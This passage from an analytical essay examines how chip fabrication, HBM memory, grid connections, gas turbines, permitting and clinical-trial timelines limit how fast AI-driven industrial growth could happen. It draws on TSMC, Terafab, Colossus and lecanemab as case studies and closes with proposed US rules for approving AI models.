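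In July, Wei said that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Packages are also getting larger. TSMC now produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages with nine and fourteen times that area. Fewer large packages fit on each base wafer, so TSMC has built a pilot line that uses larger panels and expects production in a couple of years.

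Memory is made in separate fabs, which have their own backlog. HBM usually takes about half a year to produce, including stacking, and needs considerably more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. Memory makers are building very large fabs, but ASML's managers said in July that the new capacity would arrive in phases over the coming years. ASML expected its sales of machines for memory to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced processors. One sign of the shortage is a memory company's gross margin of 86%, which Wei told analysts he envied.

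These inputs are complements, so doubling processor wafers yields few extra AI chips if HBM grows by only 20%. The bottleneck can move within a year. In January, TSMC's managers said its own wafers were the main limit on AI, ahead of electricity, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By July, packaging was limiting customers as well.

### Terafab

Money and urgency might shorten these delays. Elon Musk is testing this with Terafab, a planned chip complex in Texas that would supply his companies Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) puts the investment at $16.8 billion, which is a lot for a newcomer but only about a quarter of TSMC's investment budget for 2026.

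By late September 2026, workers at SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab chip plant had poured concrete foundations and were still clearing land, according to Jin (2026), *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*. In October, Musk gave 2028 as the target for volume production and called the schedule "very aggressive" (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (Tom's Hardware) narrows the target to the third or fourth quarter of 2028 and adds that suppliers will speed up their deliveries.

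Terafab's first EUV machine should arrive in mid-2027 and could then sit idle until the building is ready, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. Musk seems to have got around the queue for at least his first lithography machine, but construction may hold him up instead. Faster delivery to Terafab doesn't increase the world's supply, because while ASML is selling everything it can make, another customer has to wait longer.

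Even if Terafab meets its schedule, it will be no faster than the industry's usual pace. Analysts were already asking TSMC about the project in April 2026. Volume production in late 2028 would come 27 to 32 months after that, which is within the two to three years Wei gives for building a fab. TSMC's additional Tainan fab, announced six months later, is due to start production earlier. Matching TSMC would still be remarkable for a company that has never made advanced chips.

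Terafab lacks a proven process and people who have run one, but it may get both from TSMC. 张 reports that the two are discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity, and that Wei would consider various arrangements as long as TSMC operates the fab. If they agree, Terafab will be weaker evidence about what an outsider can do with money alone.

Terafab's larger goals are much further off. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reports that 700,000 of the million would be memory. The other 300,000 a month would be processors, or 3.6 million a year. An EUV machine rated at 230 wafers an hour makes about a million exposures a year if it averages half that speed. An advanced processor wafer needs about 20 exposures, so one machine can serve about 50,000 wafers a year. By this rough calculation, Terafab would need about 70 EUV machines for its processors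 alone, more than ASML's entire output in 2026.

Caution also slows construction. Wei told analysts in July that each customer gives him an honest forecast, but that the forecasts add up to more than he can believe. A fab that opens during a slump loses heavily, so TSMC discounts the forecasts and sends people to check whether customers' data centres are being built. It has become bolder, with a 2026 budget that is about 60% of its total spending over the previous three years. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that nearly 20 of its fabs were under construction in October. Wei still could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. A government could remove this hesitation by guaranteeing purchases, but construction would still take as long.

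### How long a wafer takes

An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, in which machines repeatedly add material, print a pattern and etch some of the material away. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days for each patterned layer, so a wafer with about 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough check. In any steady production line,

wafers in process = wafers started per day × days each wafer takes

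so the size of the unfinished stock reveals the cycle time. TSMC held inventory worth 80 to 87 days of its production costs in the first three quarters of 2026. The inventory includes raw materials, finished chips and simpler products that take less time. On the other hand, a half-finished wafer counts at only part of its final cost, which makes the cycle look shorter than it is. The figure fits a cycle of about three months or more.

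Wafers spend much of this time waiting for a free machine, and the waiting grows steeply as a fab approaches full use. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is proportional to

u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. This gives 4 at 80% use, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A fab could therefore deliver each wafer much sooner by leaving machines idle, but it would produce fewer wafers, which is a bad trade during a shortage. Fabs do let a few urgent batches jump the queue. These can finish in perhaps two thirds of the usual time, and every other batch waits a little longer.

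In process research, the cycle time is also the length of an experiment. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait for the finished wafer to find out whether the transistors work. If each round takes 100 days, ten experiments that each depend on the previous one take 2.7 years, however quickly the engineer reads the results. This is the *D* × *t* limit from the dispute over Kelly's essay, and it applies much more to the chip technology loop than to software.

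Engineers can reduce the delay from full wafer runs by treating wafers in the same batch differently, which lets them test many ideas in parallel. They also run short experiments of only a few steps, which can answer a narrow question within days. A better researcher would choose these tests well and need fewer full runs. But some defects come from the interaction of steps that are hundreds of operations apart, and engineers can find these only by completing a wafer.

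### What AI could speed up

A shortage of new factories would slow the growth of the chip supply but not stop it. Davidson and colleagues inferred that factories take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. If production continued at that rate and no chips were retired, the stock would double after one year and triple after two. If output rose by 30% in the second year, the stock would reach 3.3 times its starting size. New capacity therefore adds little within two years, and existing factories would supply most of the growth in a fast takeoff. In models where research labour and chips are complements, tripling the chips triples the ceiling on research.

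Chipmakers can increase output from existing plants while new ones are being built. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose by about 45% between the first and third quarters of 2026, before any of its three new 3-nanometre fabs had opened. Some of that came from higher prices and from 2-nanometre lines that TSMC was already ramping up. TSMC was also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and getting more wafers out of each fab. ASML sells upgrades for machines already in use, and its finance chief said in October that these add capacity quickly without more floor space.

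AI could probably help most with designing chips for existing production lines. The A14 process, after five to seven years of preparation, will offer 25 to 30% lower power use at the same speed as 2-nanometre chips, or 10 to 15% more speed at the same power. Design has contributed much more. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated in 2023 that a single Nvidia chip could run AI models a thousand times faster than one from ten years earlier, and that only a factor of about 2.5 came from better manufacturing processes. Nobody can repeat all of those gains, since a large part came from doing arithmetic with shorter numbers, which are already down to four bits.

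AI already does some chip design work. Google researchers reported in 2021 that a machine-learning system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used the system for several generations of its own AI chips, though other researchers dispute how much better it is than older software. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit, and engineers built the change into an upcoming chip. Designing a complete chip also requires an architecture and a long search for errors.

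Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, 4 months to print and 2 months to package and test. If AI makes the design ten times faster, the total falls from 30 months to 8.4, which is short enough to produce a new design within a fast takeoff. An error that only appears in the finished silicon would add about four months, so careful checking would be more valuable than speeding up the design further. The old chips would also remain in use during the year or so that factories would need to replace them.

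Higher yield offers a smaller gain with a firm limit. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of perfect chips is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A large AI chip of 8 square centimetres with 0.1 defects per square centimetre has a yield of 45%. Halving the defects increases it to 67%, which means 49% more good chips from the same wafers. Removing every defect would give 2.2 times as many. The real gains are smaller, because manufacturers already sell chips with a few faulty sections switched off. AI could help find the causes of defects in the enormous amount of data that fabs collect, though each proposed cure still needs test wafers.

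Reallocating existing capacity can be much quicker than adding more, but it works only once. High-performance computing was already 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If TSMC could shift all its other production to high-performance computing, that category would grow by 47%. Wei said in July that TSMC was balancing wafers between AI processors and ordinary central processors, because AI agents need both. A developer has more room to reallocate the chips it already owns. If a quarter of them do research and the rest serve customers, moving them all to research would quadruple its experiments within days, but it would lose most of its income.

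Installing and qualifying machines takes long enough that saving time there could matter, although there is less evidence that AI can do it. Engineers have to adjust each machine until its results match those of the others. Intel has long shortened this work by copying every detail of a working fab, down to the layout of the pipes. Faster measurement also helps, and ASML says its newest tool for checking the alignment of layers is 60% more productive than the last. An AI that predicted the right settings could reduce the number of test rounds. If a new line needs three complete rounds of wafers at 100 days each, testing takes about ten months, and getting the settings right the first time would save more than six months.

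## Lead times for power and data centres

An AI chip can't be used until it is in a building with enough electricity and cooling. The largest sites now need more than a gigawatt (GW) of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. A developer has to obtain the building, the power and the equipment that connects them, and the building usually takes the least time.

### The building

Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, contractors began clearing land in May 2024 and the first building was running 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Contractors built the eight buildings in overlapping stages, so the campus grew from 103 megawatts (MW) to about 824 MW over the next 13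 months. These figures are for IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%.

Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless it has better evidence. This allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. Starting with an existing building saves the time needed to build up to the roof, but the later work still takes time.

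### The connection queue

Connecting to the grid takes three to seven years in the United States, according to Bruce Bateman, a semiconductor analyst at Omdia. He adds that over 2,100 GW of projects are waiting, more than the capacity of the American grid. Most of that is proposed power plants and batteries, not data centres, and developers will abandon most of it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 14% of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. Data centres wait in a separate queue. By late 2025, large customers had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 200 GW, more than double the state's record demand of about 85 GW.

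Before a grid operator agrees to connect a large data centre, engineers simulate the network to check that nothing would overload on the hottest day or if a line failed. The results depend on who else is connecting, so when an applicant drops out, the engineers may have to repeat the studies for everyone behind it in the queue. Developers often apply in several places and withdraw later, which adds to the delays. The wait is therefore partly administrative (studies, queue rules and negotiations over who pays for upgrades) and partly physical (making transformers and building lines).

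The time for grid studies adds to the time for manufacturing and construction because a utility usually can't order equipment until the studies show what it needs. If a five-year wait consists of two years of studies and three of manufacturing and construction, software that finished the studies in a week would cut the wait to about three years. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, has been developing AI tools with Google since 2025 to speed up its studies. A utility could save more time by ordering standard transformers in advance, but then someone has to pay for equipment that may sit unused.

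### Transformers, turbines and new power plants

In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that the average wait was about 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. Siemens plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50%, but only by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

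A developer who wants to generate power instead of waiting for it will probably need gas turbines, which also have a queue. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. GE Vernova had said in its *2025 Investor Update* (2025) that it was on track to produce 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the 116 GW backlog would take almost six years to build. Orders and reservations had stood at about 80 GW at the end of 2025, so customers were booking turbines much faster than the factories could build them. About half of the 80 GW was reservations, some of which may never become orders.

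Penrod reports that Siemens was quoting lead times of three years or more in August. The shortage of gas turbines has attracted another supplier. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the U.S. market while GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power expand production.

Building other kinds of power plant doesn't easily avoid these delays. Solar farms are quick to build, but a data centre that runs all night also needs batteries or a grid connection. The first of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia took ten years from the start of construction to commercial operation.

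### Colossus

xAI, now part of SpaceX, avoided most of these waits when it built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024 and estimates that computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips was online by 2 September, 131 days later. gentic.news gives the better-known figure of 122 days, from the start of construction to a first training run in July. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's start date, since even 31 July is only 98 days after 24 April. By either count, xAI took about four months, a quarter of the time the first building at Abilene needed.

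xAI saved construction time by moving into a former Electrolux factory, and it brought in gas turbines on trailers to generate electricity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines on a site with a permit for 15. xAI also built its own substations, which *The Factory That Changed Everything* says took 97 days, compared with the 12 to 18 months the local utility needed. By spring 2025, the site was getting 150 MW from the grid and had another 150 MW of batteries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. xAI still needed the grid, but it could run the chips for months before the connection was ready.

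xAI repeated the method on a larger scale for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates land clearing next to an existing Memphis building to February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power less than eight months later and 946 MW by mid-June 2026. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports that xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old Duke Energy power plant it had bought. In May 2026 Colossus 2 had no grid power, and Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in satellite images, with a capacity of 1.3 GW.

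In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its gas turbines needed no air permit because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act, saying the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes. The Justice Department tried to end the case, but the court refused. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 30 October the judge ruled that the plant is not an exempt "mobile source" and let the suit go ahead.

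The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Over a year, that comes to $45 million if the court treats the whole plant as one violation, or $1.2 billion if it counts each of the 27 turbines in the complaint separately. Even the larger sum is less than the $1.25 billion that Anthropic alone pays each month for computing capacity at the two Colossus sites, so it would not have made waiting for a permit cheaper. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt xAI far more, because it has told the court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. But xAI expects to finish a permanent plant, which has a permit, in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*. It may no longer need the mobile turbines by the time the case ends.

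### Other ways around the queue

Generating power on site is now common. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of Stargate's seven American sites use on-site gas to avoid the grid queue. This usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, while Epoch AI estimates the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's analysts argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think (summarised in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*), and developers' willingness to pay for turbines supports their argument.

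Renting turbines gets harder as more companies do it. According to Cleanview, xAI's commitments made up 67% of the order book of Solaris, the main company renting turbines to xAI. The next customer has to find another supplier or wait for manufacturers to build new turbines.

Data centres could connect sooner if they cut their consumption in the few hours of highest demand, because existing power plants have spare capacity the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new customers went without 0.25% of their electricity, equivalent to about 22 hours a year at full power. The Abilene data centre cost about $31.2 billion. If that investment lasts five years, 22 idle hours cost about $16 million, far less than a year's delay. The estimate leaves out local grid limits, so some sites would still need new lines.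 Testing was also at an early stage in 2025, when the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 chips in Phoenix by a quarter for three hours.

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites that each have spare power. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Developers who build abroad avoid the American queue but face other risks. The United Arab Emirates plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and developers planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. Its chips need American export licences, and the war with Iran has made the region more dangerous. Bateman reports that strikes on Qatar in March 2026 removed a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. China, unlike the United States, is constrained more by chips than by power. It added more than 400 GW of generating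 capacity in 2024, but American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

The most ambitious proposal is to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there is no grid to wait for. Satellites can lose heat only by radiation. A panel at 27°C emits at most about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiator, as well as about three square kilometres of solar panels. Musk has assumed 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, so the data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $15 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, or $2 billion at $200, a price that Google's researchers think is possible by the mid-2030s. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite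 with one H100 in November 2025, whereas the Abilene data centre has the equivalent of a million. Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to matter in a takeoff that starts this decade, and they would need as many chips as data centres on the ground.

### Power or chips in 2026

Chips and power are complements:

usable compute = min(chips delivered, available power ÷ power per chip)

In November 2025 power seemed scarcer than chips, at least for Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it might have chips in stock that it could not plug in. By January 2026, TSMC's managers saw chips as the tighter limit, though they could judge their customers' power supply only from outside.

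Data centres opened late. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of total power. The table compares those forecasts with the IT power that Epoch AI lists for late November 2026, plus 20 to 50% for overheads.

| Site | Forecast month in 2026 | IT power in late November | Implied total power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon, New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | 1.2–1.6 GW | Passed, date unclear |
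| Colossus 2 | February | 1,246 MW | 1.5–1.9 GW | Passed between April and mid-June |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March | 636 MW | 0.8–1.0 GW | Probably not passed |
| Meta Prometheus | May | 676 MW | 0.8–1.0 GW | Probably not passed |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July | 824 MW | 1.0–1.2 GW | Probably passed around November |

Colossus 2 and Abilene were only a few months late, while Fayetteville (which Epoch AI had called borderline) and Prometheus were already more than six months behind. Bateman cites a more pessimistic projection that 30 to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 across the whole industry will slip to 2028. This is compatible with Epoch AI's findings, because Epoch AI follows the largest and best-funded projects. Some of those projects are also slipping further. In September 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank promised 1.5 GW at two Stargate sites within 18 months, according to TechRepublic's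 *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. By April 2026, Epoch AI expected the larger site, in Milam County, Texas, to be complete only in late 2028.

Power may not have caused these delays, since a shortage of chips, cooling equipment or workers can also hold up a building. Chips were probably the tighter constraint for the industry as a whole in 2026, while the availability of power determined which sites could open and when. Developers with enough money could get power quickly by buying turbines, but wafers and memory were so scarce that a company could get more only by outbidding another buyer.

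Better chips also ease the power shortage. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. This implies that computing per megawatt grows by about 43% a year. A developer who couldn't get more electricity could still raise a site's computing capacity by replacing old chips with new ones, if new ones were available.

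Relieving one shortage therefore tends to expose another. Suppose a developer orders everything for a new site on the same day, with a grid connection due in 60 months, a transformer in 30 and a building in 16. The site opens after 60 months. Generating power on site removes the wait for the grid but not for the transformer, so the site opens after 30 months. If the developer also finds a spare transformer, the site opens after 16 months, when the building is finished. Faster electrical work would then help only if the building also went up faster. AI that shortened only the grid studies would save some of the 30 months between the transformer's arrival and the grid connection, but the site would still have to wait for the transformer. In a takeoff lasting a year or so, most of the new power would have to come from sites that were already under construction when it began.

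## Records of permits, inspections and trials

The wait for a new factory or power plant includes time spent getting permission as well as time spent building. Governments can waive permit requirements, so it matters how much of the wait those requirements cause. The records don't show this cleanly, because developers design, raise money and order equipment while officials study their plans, so a three-year review may delay a project by three years or not at all.

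### Federal environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, such as granting a permit or opening federal land. Only the largest cases need a full environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of these statements. The median time from the notice that opens a review to the final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Agencies then took a median of 2.8 months to announce a decision.

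People who want faster permits usually quote a figure higher than the median. According to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026), White House economists put the recent average at 4.2 years. The average is higher than the median because a few reviews take far longer than the rest, including 15 of the 1,903 that took between 13 and 14 years. The median is the better guide to a typical project, though a developer choosing a site also has to consider the risk of a very long review.

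About 99% of federal environmental reviews take a shorter form, either an environmental assessment or a categorical exclusion for routine kinds of action. The environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 averaged 9.6 months. The Council's review times also include pauses, some of which developers caused. The Center for Progressive Reform, which is sceptical of the case for loosening the law, finds that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

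A privately funded data centre on private land may not need a NEPA review, but it will usually need an air permit if it has its own turbines. According to the journal American Affairs, a 2017 Commerce Department report ranked the rules that manufacturers found most obstructive. A provision of the Clean Water Act came first, followed by two provisions of the Clean Air Act, and NEPA was not in the top ten.

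### Permits for chip factories

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took an average of 918 days from the start of construction to production, up from 665 in the 1990s. Chinese fabs took 675 days and Taiwanese ones 642.

VerWey counts from the start of construction, so the permits a company needs before breaking ground can't explain the eight-month gap he finds between the United States and China, though he blames permits for part of the American delay. Time spent on those earlier permits is additional. He cites a White House finding that Clean Air Act permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. If no other work happened during that time, an American fab would take 42 to 48 months, with these permits accounting for roughly 30 to 40% of the total and construction for the other 30 months.

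Rules can also slow a fab that is already running. Intel made 150 to 200 changes to machines and processes at a plant in Oregon under a flexible air permit, which capped total emissions instead of requiring approval for each change. VerWey reports that the permit saved the company hundreds of business days. The chip technology loop depends on changing processes often, so this kind of permit could matter more to it than the permit to build the fab.

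When VerWey wrote, Congress was preparing subsidies for new fabs, and he warned that accepting a subsidy might trigger a full NEPA review. Three years later, Congress dealt with most of this problem in the *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), which exempts a subsidised fab from NEPA if work began by the end of 2024, if the aid is a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants cover no more than 10% of the cost. Companies had already started building the largest subsidised fabs when the act passed. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Chip Money Sparks Debate Over Plants’ Environmental Impact* quotes a former federal permitting official who pointed out that exempt fabs would still need federal air and water permits.

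### Federal changes since 2025

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 MW and for factories that make their chips, transformers and turbines. It also told agencies to offer federal land for data centres and to presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. A president can't suspend the Clean Air Act or local zoning rules by order, so the order mainly speeds up the federal government's part of the process.

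Congress went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. Opponents of a project used to have six years to sue over its environmental review, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval and stop construction. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that opponents now have 150 days and that the court can only send the review back for correction. Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

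The new law gives agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement, but Congress already set a two-year deadline in 2023. Only 41% of the statements finished in 2024 took two years or less. Many of those reviews began before the deadline existed, so it's too early to say whether agencies will meet it.

*Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill* (ABC News, 2026) reported the deal on 30 September, after years of failed attempts, and Trump signed the bill only nine weeks later. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency also curbed states' power to review pipelines, mines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act the same week as the signing.

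### Local opposition

The federal changes leave towns and counties free to refuse a data centre through zoning. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures to restrict construction in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

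Local councils have also adopted moratoria that block new projects for a fixed period, often while officials write zoning rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that anger over data centres and electricity prices helped elect many Democrats in November, and that Oregon's two senators tried to amend the permitting bill to ban data centres on public land. The same anger influenced the bill, which makes data centres pay for the transmission lines they require.

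A local refusal often moves or changes a project without ending it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so 41 measures leave developers many other places to build. But few of those places have spare grid capacity, and refusals there would cause longer delays.

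### Building in China and the Gulf

Nuclear plants allow a better comparison between countries than fabs do, because companies have built the same reactor design under different governments. Vogtle 3 in Georgia and Sanmen 1 in China are both Westinghouse AP1000s. Vogtle took 10.4 years from first concrete to commercial operation, and Sanmen took 9.4. Sanmen took only a year less despite China's much more favorable rules, because it was the first AP1000 and had trouble with the design's new coolant pumps. Chinese companies have since built many reactors in five to seven years each, with experienced crews and suppliers that have steady orders.

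The United Arab Emirates' regulator licensed construction of the Barakah nuclear plant in about 19 months, partly by relying on South Korea's review of the same design, while American regulators took 46 months to license Vogtle. The first Barakah reactor then took 8.7 years to reach commercial operation. It was structurally complete by 2018. Although the government badly wanted the plant, the regulator didn't let the reactor start until 2020 because the operator's staff were not ready.

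VerWey's figures for fabs also suggest that permissive rules are only part of the explanation. Fabs in Southeast Asia took 781 days on average between 1990 and 2020, the longest of any region, even though Singapore's industrial estates offer chipmakers plots that already have power and roads. Preparing sites in advance is still a sensible way to shorten the wait, since officials can do most of their work before a tenant is known.

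In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have a structural advantage in a fast industrial build-out. Such a state might develop human-level AI later than its rivals and still build up its industry first. The record so far suggests an advantage of months for a fab and a few years for a reactor. That advantage would grow if robots shortened the building work, because permits would then make up more of the total time.

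### One drug from first dose to approval

No chip factory has to wait for a drug approval, but drug trials are the best place to see how biology, logistics and rules each contribute to a delay, because companies publish the dates. Lecanemab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease developed by the Japanese company Eisai, took almost 13 years from the first human dose in 2010 to full American approval in July 2023. Eisai's trial records and announcements give roughly this breakdown:

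| Stage | Months | Main reason for the time |
|---|---|---|
| First safety trial | 27 | Raising the dose step by step in small groups |
| Phase 2, until the last of 856 patients joined | 47 | Recruitment |
| Phase 2, treating the last patients | 18 | Biology |
| Analysing the results and preparing phase 3 | 10 | Planning and paperwork |
| Phase 3, until the last of 1,795 patients joined | 24 | Recruitment |
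| Phase 3, treating the last patients | 18 | Biology |
| Analysing the results and applying for approval | 3 | Paperwork |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 6 | Review |

Recruitment took almost half of the 153 months, and waiting to see how the disease progressed took about a quarter. Planning, paperwork and review together took an eighth, so an AI that did all the paperwork instantly and a regulator that approved the drug the same day would have saved at most 19 months.

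AI could probably help more with recruitment. Eisai screened about 6,000 people to find 1,795 patients for its phase 3 trial. Software that reads medical records could find likely candidates, and newer blood tests could rule many people out before an expensive brain scan. But patients still have to agree to take part, and clinics need staff to treat them.

Faster recruitment could shorten the follow-up as well. If a drug's benefit grows steadily, halving the follow-up halves the difference between treated and untreated patients, and the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. For a trial like lecanemab's phase 3, with a follow-up of *t* months and recruitment *k* times as fast as Eisai's, the total in months is about

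24 × (18/*t*)² / *k* + *t*

Eisai's trial took 42 months, with recruitment at its actual speed (*k* = 1) and 18 months of follow-up (*t* = 18). With recruitment ten times as fast, the same trial would take 20 months, and one with 4,000 patients and 12 months of follow-up would take 17. With recruitment a hundred times as fast, a trial of about 20,000 patients would still take eight months. A shorter trial would miss side effects that appear late.

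A biomarker can save more time if regulators accept it. Lecanemab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Eisai announced in July 2018 that the drug had cleared amyloid in a phase 2 trial, and the FDA gave it accelerated approval on that evidence in January 2023. If the FDA had accepted the evidence in 2018, patients could have had the drug about four years sooner.

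The FDA had a good reason to wait, because nobody knew in 2018 whether clearing amyloid helped patients. Aducanumab, an earlier antibody, also cleared amyloid, but its two large trials gave conflicting results on whether patients benefited. The rule made Eisai run a phase 3 trial of lecanemab that was needed anyway, and only that trial showed that the drug slowed decline, by 27% over 18 months.

AI has so far shortened drug development mainly before the first human dose. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease. It had a candidate ready for safety testing in about 18 months, a stage that usually takes several years to reach. The first volunteer took the drug in November 2021. Phase 2 results came three years later, although the trial had only 71 patients and treated them for 12 weeks. Most of those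 three years went on safety trials, preparation and recruitment, which the AI hadn't changed.

Better drug design could also reduce failures. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, well above the historical average. About 40% passed phase 2, which is typical, though few had reached that phase. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, while phase 2 tests whether the drug works against the disease, which depends on biology that researchers may not yet understand.

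### Approval for AI models

No American law yet requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Another, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

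Requiring approval before release would probably do little to slow the software loop. While officials examined a model, its developer could use it internally to write code, run experiments and design the next one. The developer would lose revenue and user feedback, which would slow its chip purchases more than its research.

A rule that covered internal use would have a much larger effect. If approval took two months and each three-month training run depended on the model before it, each round would take five months, and the maximum would fall from four rounds a year to 2.4. Drug law works this way, since a company needs permission to test a drug on people as well as to sell it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth are the closest of the proposals to such a rule, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a fast takeoff could be nearly over by then.

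### Would competition defeat the rules?

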